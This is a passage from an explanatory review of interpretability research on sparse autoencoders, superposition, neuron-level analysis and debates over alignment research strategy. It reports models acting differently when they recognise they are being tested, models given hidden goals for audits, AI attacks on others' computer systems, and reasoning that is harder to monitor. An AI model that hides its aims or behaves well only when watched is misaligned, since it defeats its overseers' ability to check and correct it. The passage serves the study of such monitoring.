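   ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

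5. People, or another language model, look at the text on which each feature is active and describe what it seems to represent.

This is an ordinary autoencoder's loss plus a penalty, weighted by λ, on the total strength of the active features. The penalty keeps most features at zero. Multiplying each strength by the length of dᵢ prevents training from lowering the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

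The pentagon shows how the penalty can help an autoencoder find the right features. Suppose the activations lie along the direction of feature 1, with length 1. An autoencoder that has learned all five directions can reproduce them from feature 1 alone, with a total strength of 1. It can also use the two neighbours, but each would need a strength of 1.62, for a total of 3.24. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is more than three times as large for the second.

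An autoencoder learns without labels, so researchers have no correct answers to check its features against. They want features that people can understand and that the model uses, and a low loss is only a proxy for this. In their early work, Bricken and colleagues relied on toy models with known features, where they could check whether the autoencoder had found the right ones. They avoided more powerful algorithms because these might find features in the activations that the language model could not access.

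### A model with 512 neurons

"Towards Monosemanticity", published in October 2023, applied sparse autoencoders to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion sets of activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

One feature was active mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron corresponded to the feature. When the researchers held the feature at a high value, the model wrote Arabic script.

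To find out whether typical features were as clear, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by the text that activates them most. The team considered anything that scored above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so Jermyn usually could not even guess what a neuron represented. These scores depend on one team member's judgement. In an automated test, the language model Claude used a description of each feature or neuron to predict which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

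An autoencoder might find patterns in the text that the model does not use. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the model's weights and training a new autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. The new autoencoder found features for single tokens, and others that made little sense. The team also trained a second language model from a different random start. Its Arabic feature was active on nearly the same text as the first model's, with a correlation of 0.91.

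The features did not capture everything. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provided. With 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%, but the researchers expected that capturing the rest would take more and more features.

The number of features also depended on the size of the autoencoder. An autoencoder with 512 features had one that was active on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An autoencoder with 4,096 had three, one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encoded readable text. With 16,384 there were more. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that smaller autoencoders summarise some ideal set of very specific features. If so, researchers can learn something from an incomplete list, but have no obvious way to tell when a list is complete.

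### A commercial model

Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published. The team trained three autoencoders on a layer halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million usable ones.

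Some of the other features were very specific. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to many kinds of programming error, from misspelled names to division by zero. The model reported an error in correct code when the researchers raised this feature's value, and when they lowered it on faulty code, the model predicted what the code would have produced without the fault.

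This time, much of the evidence on whether features were clear came from another AI model, Claude 3 Opus, which rated how well each feature's description matched the text that activated it. Randomly chosen features again scored higher than neurons. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

The list of features was still far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They estimated that an autoencoder would need roughly a billion working features to have a separate one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

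The features Templeton and colleagues did find included some for lying, power-seeking, sycophancy, security flaws and biological weapons. They warned against reading too much into this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A feature for deception might be active whenever a model reads a crime novel. To use such a feature to detect a deceptive model, researchers would have to show that it is active when the model itself deceives someone and inactive when the model is only reading or writing about deception.

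### Checking the toy against real models

Elhage and colleagues compared their toy model with what researchers already knew about real networks. These networks have polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as neurons with one meaning. In one image classifier, polysemantic neurons are more common in the later layers, where features are presumably rarer, as the toy model would predict. But this was a weak test, because Elhage and colleagues had built the model partly to explain polysemantic neurons. They expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less sure about the geometric shapes.

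Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more directly in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, using seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used sparse probing, which trains a linear probe to detect a known feature from the activations of at most k neurons. If a probe works well with k = 1, a single neuron carries most of the information, but if it needs several neurons, the feature may be spread across them. They probed for more than 100 features, including the language of a text and the grammatical role of a word.

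The clearest evidence of superposition came from 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meanings differ from those of their parts. In the early layers, many single neurons could tell a compound word from other phrases containing just one of its two words, but these neurons also activated on a wide variety of unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues could separate "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed by adding up the activations of three such neurons. Two-word phrases suit this kind of storage because only one can end at any given token, so they never interfere by being active together.

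They also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. A neuron that filters out interference should have large input weights and a large negative bias, which suppresses false readings as the slight negative bias does in the pentagon. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers fitted this description much better than later ones.

In the toy model, the most important features often had their own dimension. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in the middle layers of language models, where some neurons seemed to respond only to a general context, such as French text. Switching off one such neuron increased loss on French by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest.

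Probing has limits as a test of superposition. A probe that needs three neurons might be combining three clear features rather than detecting one feature spread across those neurons. For example, a model could represent living female footballers with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "footballer". It is also nearly impossible to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because it might respond to something else so rare that no sample includes it. Since the researchers chose the features in advance, probing can show how a model stores a particular feature but cannot produce a complete list of the model's features.

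The sparse autoencoders are less direct evidence on this question, because their loss forces them to describe activations as a few active directions whether or not the model stores its features that way. The test with shuffled weights shows that training gives the activations structure beyond what comes from the text, but it doesn't show that this structure consists of separate directions.

The toy model's assumption that features are independent has held up worst. Bricken and colleagues concluded that features in real models are often highly correlated and have similar effects on the next token, so the models pack them more densely and with more structure than the toy did. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) showed in a new toy model that overlap between correlated features can strengthen the right signal instead of adding noise. The features then form clusters of related meanings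 and circular patterns like those in real language models. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) adds that treating features as independent directions loses information when their arrangement matters. This is a problem for sparse autoencoders, which return a list of individual directions.

Interference also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) returned to toy models to study connections that exist only because features overlap. Researchers can avoid many of these connections by explaining the model's response to one particular example. But the original hope depends on explaining how the model behaves in general, and the three consider interference a central obstacle to that.

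## Sparse autoencoders tested on safety tasks

With no correct list of features to check a sparse autoencoder against, researchers at first mostly checked how well it reproduced the model's activations. The usual measure is the explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is a set of activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Using more features on each token can raise the score, so researchers compared designs at the same number of active features. They published at least eight designs between October 2023 and December 2024, many meant to improve this trade-off.

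### What the scores missed

Another common score measures how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its real activations. Researchers usually compared this increase in the model's loss, or prediction error, with the increase from replacing the activations with zeros. For example, if the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with zeros and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder recovers (10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0), or 95%, of the loss.

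Even a small rise in loss can cancel much of the benefit of a model's training. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing. Tracing a computation through several layers would take several autoencoders, which could raise the loss further.

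Researchers also had language models describe each feature, and scored the descriptions by how well they predicted when the feature was active. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used an extreme example to show how averaging these scores can mislead. An autoencoder could devote most of its features to particular pairs of words and use the few others to copy the activations exactly. The average score would be excellent, although the features responsible for nearly all of the reconstruction would mean nothing to a person. Smith and colleagues recommended giving more weight to features that are active more often.

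High scores also did not show that a network had learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers. In many settings, autoencoders trained on these random networks scored about as well on reconstruction and descriptions as autoencoders trained on the real ones. Description scores fell to about chance only in a control where each word received a new random code every time it appeared.

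A random network still responds consistently to the same word, so an autoencoder can find a clear feature for that word. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the standard scores missed. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in random models stayed tied to one word or a few. Bricken and colleagues' test with shuffled weights had separated trained models from random ones more clearly, but their model had only one layer. Heap and colleagues found that the gap in scores narrowed as models grew.

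Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, returned to artificial data, where they knew the true features. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth design recovered 43%. This is discouraging for safety work, which often concerns rare behaviour.

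They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values. These constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for their descriptions, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, where ordinary ones scored 0.72. However, the constraint was sometimes loose. In one version, each feature's direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, enough for an overlap of 0.6 with a direction that matters. The results therefore don't settle how much autoencoders learn, but they show that the usual scores measure it poorly.

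### A test on 113 datasets

A more practical check is to use sparse autoencoders on a downstream task, a job that someone would want done even if they didn't care about interpretability. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on probing. An ordinary linear probe has a weight for each of several thousand dimensions, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers hoped that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would pick up fewer of these patterns, especially when data were scarce or faulty.

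They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on each text and record its activations at the last token.
2. Convert the activations into an autoencoder's features, keep the 16 or 128 that differ most between the two classes, and train a classifier on them.
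3. Train five standard kinds of classifier directly on the activations. These are the baselines, the simpler existing methods that a new one has to beat.
4. Pick whichever method does best on a set of validation examples, and measure its performance on separate test examples. Do this once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without.

The last step guards against luck. With enough autoencoders to choose from, one will probably beat the baselines on the test examples by chance, but someone using the method would not know in advance which one.

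With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one class much rarer than the other, and mislabeling up to half the examples. The autoencoder probes still did not improve average performance. They often did worse than an ordinary linear probe on eight further tests in which the new texts differed from the training texts.

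In one of those tests, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the autoencoder had a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". Kantamneni and colleagues scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example with the property above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, did respond in several languages. A description written from English examples cannot show whether a feature will respond in other languages.

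The choice of baseline also mattered. An Anthropic team had reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes had a slight advantage when they used the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once a baseline could learn which tokens to use.

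The autoencoders did unexpectedly well at one task, finding wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A single feature that responded to ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels, and those labels often turned out to be wrong. An ordinary linear probe revealed the same problem, but the single feature classified the mislabelled examples correctly more often than the probe, which had been trained on the wrong labels.

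### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to safety, recognising when a user is asking for help with something harmful. A useful detector has to cope with disguises it has never seen, so they used different disguises for training and testing. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, with four kinds in training and two others in the test. They also made harmful-sounding requests innocent by changing what the model had to do with the text. Training prompts asked it, for example, only to count the words, while test prompts asked it to repeat the text in capitals or list synonyms. They had 4,046 training examples and 3,850 unfamiliar test examples.

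A linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, a probe did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

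They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction to check whether it had lost relevant information. The AUC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A probe with an AUC of 0.999 ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in a thousand, while a probe with an AUC of 0.95 does so in one pair in twenty. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

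The team could not tell why the sparse probes did badly. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may do so and the autoencoder failed to learn them. The experiment, along with other groups' disappointing results on steering models and removing dangerous knowledge from them, persuaded the team to give autoencoder research a lower priority. They kept autoencoders as one tool among others, but thought the field had probably invested too much in them.

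The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected the data before training its final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws without an autoencoder, by looking at the text on which a linear probe was most active.

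### The task or the tool

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought these experiments were weaker evidence about autoencoders than they seemed. He thought they instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Even if an autoencoder perfectly listed a model's features, he argued, sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had made a similar concession about their own tests.

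Marks also concluded from the strong baselines that if a simple, uninterpreted classifier can do a job, interpretability of any kind is less necessary for that job. Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that safety researchers need to detect harmful intent, so a tool that fails to find it has a real weakness. Nanda's pessimism was also based on several failed applications and on known defects of autoencoders.

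They agreed more about the original goal. Elhage and colleagues had wanted a complete list of features to rule out deception, and Marks accepted that people who supported autoencoders for that reason should be much less hopeful. Marks had never relied on a complete list, and expected interpretability to be most useful where nobody can collect the labelled examples that a probe needs. For instance, a model might say what it believes to be true or what it expects a person to believe. When people don't know the truth themselves, they can't write examples that distinguish the two behaviours.

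An autoencoder needs no labels, so it can also find things nobody was looking for. Researchers have used autoencoders to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing, and that models sometimes plan ahead. In an auditing exercise, Marks and others gave a model a hidden goal, and researchers who did not know what it was tried to identify it. Autoencoders helped them find it, but Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well.

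### DeepMind changes direction

Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now worked on particular safety problems, starting with the simplest methods.

The researchers had spent much of 2024 improving their autoencoders' reconstruction at a given sparsity, and they now called this a significant tactical error. They had established some basics, such as that the method worked on large models, but did not know how much reconstruction error was acceptable or what reducing it would let them do. They had learned far more from testing autoencoders on tasks. They still considered autoencoders powerful for discovery, but thought that a researcher who already knows what to look for should build a dataset and study it directly.

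Their main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the measured rate fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. A team led by Jack Lindsey then used a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that researchers add or subtract to change its behaviour. They took a pair of contrasting prompts and calculated the difference between the activations these produced, which gave a direction v for awareness of being tested. During the tests they subtracted it:

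h ← h − αv

Here h is the model's activation and α sets the strength of the change. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

That figure doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the steering only partly removed its awareness of the tests. Changing a model's activations can also cause bad behaviour by itself, and Nanda and colleagues say ruling this out is a core difficulty of such work. Even so, a method based on the model's internals showed that the 0% had been misleading. Autoencoder features did no better than the vector from a single pair of prompts, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

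### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's researchers kept the autoencoder but replaced its list of features with ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes the method. Subhash Kantamneni, who had co-led the study of 113 datasets, and Marks were both on the team. The team objected that sparse autoencoders' features leave unpredictable gaps and that somebody still has to work out what each feature means.

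The method uses two language models, both copied from the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a short text z about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the text and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training reduces the error ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error.

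This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, since the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that starting point. Explained variance was 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training.

Those figures are no better than many sparse autoencoders achieve, so the case for the method depends on its practical uses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language.

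In another test, Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activations already mentioned that word. The researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model then completed the rhyme with words such as "mouse" and "house" instead. The explanation therefore roughly described something that affected the model's output.

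The explanations also contain false statements. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check important findings by other means.

During the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the explanations showed that the model sometimes took a situation for a test without saying so. Nobody can directly check what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measurements changed as expected. Signs of awareness were more common in tests than in conversations with real users, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. They also gave the method to AI agents that had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model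 misbehaved. These agents succeeded more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the model's training data, which the earlier auditing agents had needed.

Sparse autoencoders did not disappear. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described work on a new variant in June.

### The return to neurons

Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons do not. Cammarata had helped establish the older view through work with Chris Olah on the image classifier InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer had made sense to them.

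Cammarata retrained the classifier with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Between 99% and 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. Among versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, the smaller networks had neurons that covered broader concepts, not combinations of unrelated things. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars where a large one had several for different kinds of car.

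This conflicts with the toy model, in which a network with more features than dimensions stores unrelated features in overlapping directions. However, the toy model could not have behaved like Cammarata's networks, because its features were mostly independent random numbers and no broader concept, such as "car", could stand for several of them.

For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimated that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. Some neurons that appear to mix functions can be explained by how they developed. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence of letters.

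Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how far down into the weak activations one looks. Bricken and colleagues had deliberately included weak activations when they judged neurons, so the results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion from Goodfire, tested how much weak activations matter. On each token they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model's main neuron layers to zero, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning about small rises in loss applies to this result too. They also had AI agents describe neurons, and another model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. However, the comparison passages were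 random text, which is easier to rule out than text similar to what activates the neuron. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so anyone trying to explain its output would have more to read.

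Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reached a conclusion similar to Cammarata's by looking at what a neuron does instead of what activates it. A neuron in these models affects later layers by adding a fixed set of numbers, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active for a question about a password-cracking program and for another about the author of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron made the model more likely to write "John", since the program is called John the Ripper.

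### How far this conflicts with superposition

These results are evidence against the idea that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but networks could still store more features than they have dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, a shared set of 4,096 numbers that carries information from layer to layer. If the neurons have more than 4,096 distinct meanings, the directions for those meanings cannot all be at right angles, however clear each neuron is. Templeton and colleagues and the DeepMind team trained their autoencoders on this stream. There is also still good evidence for some mixing within neurons, since Gurnee and colleagues found early-layer neurons that responded to compound words and to many unrelated phrases.

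Neurons with clear descriptions may still be less useful for safety than they seem. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) compared the Goodfire results with the original reasons for studying interpretability, which included explaining and anticipating harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it in those situations, just as the living-room feature failed in French.

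In practical tests, neurons had much the same strengths and weaknesses as autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Unlike autoencoders, neurons need no extra training, because they are already part of the model.

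### Anthropic changes direction

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more of what it is doing. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect the activations directly. Anthropic also needed to investigate real incidents,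 such as its models' attacks on other people's computer systems, which often meant finding out what a model was responding to when it acted.

### The toy-model line on the four questions

The toy model left out most of what makes a real network hard to interpret. The researchers knew its features in advance, most of those features were unrelated, and none of them represented an intention.

Some of the results carried over to real language models, where sparse autoencoders found directions that people could describe and that changed a model's behaviour when researchers altered them. But the autoencoders did not produce a complete list of features, and they were usually worse than linear probes at detecting known dangers. Researchers learned that good reconstruction is weak evidence of understanding, and that simple probes work far better than expected. The toy model's account of why neurons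 have several meanings is also more doubtful than it was in 2022, at least for most neurons in modern networks.

Developers use interpretability on the original problem, but mostly through methods other than sparse autoencoders. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 took only two prompts and drew little on the toy model. Natural language autoencoders are more similar to sparse autoencoders, since they are also trained to compress and reconstruct activations, and Anthropic has used them in audits before release.

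The mathematics of sparse autoencoders could have been developed without any concern for safety. Neuroscientists were using sparse coding to explain vision in 1996, and engineers have ordinary reasons to look inside a faulty network. But the hope of listing every feature came from worries about safety, and without that hope few laboratories would have trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on a commercial model.

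## The argument over starting from available tools

Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a side in an older argument about how to choose problems when it gave up on explaining whole networks. Some researchers think the best approach to a hard problem is to start with whatever part existing methods can handle. Others think this habit has drawn most of the field away from the problem it set out to solve.

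### Build the basic solution first

In his 2023 defence of RLHF, Christiano made a general case for starting with simple methods, separate from the dispute over whether RLHF sped up AI. He thought it was hard to work productively on the more difficult alignment problems until someone had built the basic solution. For example, a researcher might predict that training on human judgements will eventually teach a system to deceive its judges. Until someone trains a system this way, nobody can test the prediction, and most people will see little reason to worry about a flaw in an unused method.

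He also thought much of the earlier theory mattered only if learning from people took an impractical amount of feedback. Finding out how much feedback it took would show which problems were left.

Yudkowsky often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replied that engineers build complicated things in small steps, and that some of those plans were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. He also argued that a field that avoided everything commercially useful would never get practice at building this way, and would struggle to carry out its own ideas later.

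Christiano did not count every improvement to RLHF as alignment work. He wanted each project to come with an argument that it addressed an important failure, and he listed four kinds that he found promising:

- preventing failures that are too rare or too serious for developers to learn from examples in real use
- getting correct answers where people cannot easily judge the results and have no other source of feedback
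- fixing clear cases in which a model knows something it isn't telling, or knows what people want and does something else
- producing controlled examples of the worst failures, such as an agent that behaves well until it can get away with hacking its reward

The record supports the first half of his case. Researchers could measure over-optimisation and convincing wrong answers because they had models trained on feedback. There is less support for the second half, that the basic solution would lead to better ones. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *What just happened?* (2026) that the "next thing" after RLHF mostly never came, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems. Ngo also saw little difference between the early RLHF papers and the work of someone who only wanted more capable AI.

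The word "mostly" is fair, because debate training did eventually produce a result, eight years after the proposal, though no established product. Christiano explains why a first step makes later steps possible, but his argument is no reason to expect that anyone will take them. A company that profits from the first step has a strong incentive to keep improving it.

Ngo also thought that Christiano had overlooked an option. Christiano wanted to prepare for general AI built without any new insight into intelligence, and he contrasted this with trying to understand intelligence. Ngo pointed out that even if people built a system without such insight, they could still use insight into intelligence to align it.

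Christiano conceded that most of the benefits he claimed would not be real if training on human evaluations could not work at all, even with improvements, but he did not think anyone had shown that it couldn't. The known difficulties mostly begin at some unknown point above human ability, and he regarded the chance of deception despite simple countermeasures as an open empirical question.

### The streetlight objection

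In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth argued that most alignment researchers were working on what was easy instead of on anything likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compared them to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

Wentworth explained this partly by selection. Suppose Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people see is misleading. She correctly concludes she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces a few small results, and gets funding to continue. If 100 people start on each problem, and each year funders keep supporting only those with results, say 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, then after two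 years 4 people are left on the hard problem and 64 on the easy one.

The same number of researchers would work on the easy problem whether it was vital or worthless, so the popularity of tractable problems is no evidence that they are the wrong ones to work on. Wentworth acknowledged that, under his model, the easy problems could be the right ones.

Wentworth also described Carol, another newcomer, who realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors that people rely on for feedback. She briefly wonders whether anyone could manage without accurate feedback, sees nowhere to begin, and returns to an easier problem. Afterwards she may say that the easier problem will bring useful progress, or that future AI will solve the rest. Most often, according to Wentworth, she never asks whether her work bears on the original problem, because the people around her treat it as useful.

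This may well describe some researchers, but it is hard to test, because a researcher with a sound reason for working on a simpler version would say much the same things as Carol. One can tell such a researcher from someone who is flinching from the problem only by arguing about the research itself. Wentworth saw little point in answering the excuses, since he thought that somebody who flinches will always find another, and he referred readers to other essays for the argument about the research.

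In one of those essays, from July 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed a range of research proposals and argued that they missed the hard part of the problem. He expected that at some point a system's abilities would extend far beyond the situations it was trained in, while its good behaviour would not extend equally well. Many of the properties that had made it look safe would then no longer hold. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares wrote that aiming a very capable system at any chosen goal looked harder to him than choosing the goal. He attributed much of his pessimism to seeing almost nobody work on the problems he considered central, and none of it to the technical difficulty.

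If Soares is right, success on present systems is little evidence of success on later ones, and this applies to every recasting so far. But he predicts a change that nobody has yet observed, so the cases cannot confirm or refute his prediction.

### Replies to the objection

In the long discussion that followed *The Field of AI Alignment*, one participant pointed out that theorists disagree about what the hard parts are. The lists that Wentworth cited all differ, and Christiano had published 27 points of disagreement with Yudkowsky's. The participant concluded that most people must be wrong about the core problem, so a researcher who refuses to be distracted from their own idea of it may spend years on the wrong thing. They thought this had probably done as much harm as streetlighting, citing the many research programmes of 2018 that had since made little progress.

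Others said that theory lacks feedback, because a mathematician can produce elegant results for years without learning whether they apply to any real system. One commenter quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who observed that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics.

Leo Gao, who had measured over-optimisation at OpenAI, argued from the history of language research that work that seems to avoid the real problem can turn out to be how people make progress on it. For years, some linguists and computer scientists dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that missed the essence of language. Many academics thought little of GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the first major paper on how language models improve with size. Wentworth accepted Gao's point in principle and proposed testing whether a piece of work would still be relevant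 once the rest of the problem had been solved and much else had changed. He thought interpretability might pass this test if the field had about ten times as long as seemed likely.

Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He believed the field drew too heavily on undergraduates from student clubs. A commenter from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates.

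A later reviewer wrote that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a correct preference for tractable problems. This possibility doesn't arise in the joke, because the drunk knows that his keys are in the park. Suppose instead that he thinks there is a 10% chance they are under the light, where he would spot them 90% of the time, and a 90% chance they are in the dark park, where he would spot them 5% of the time. He should then start under the light, because his chance of finding them there is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, compared with 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%, in the park.

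If he finds nothing, the chance that the keys are there falls to 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1%. A second look there would succeed about 1% of the time, while a search of the park would now succeed almost 5% of the time. So the objection is weak against a first attempt with available tools, but much stronger against continuing after that attempt has failed. Image researchers' long pursuit of CIFAR-10 scores is the clearest example of continuing in this way.

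### Choosing a better proxy

Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a way to keep the benefits of measurable problems while noticing sooner when a measure has stopped being useful. They had reached this view after their disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Their procedure for a focused project is roughly as follows:

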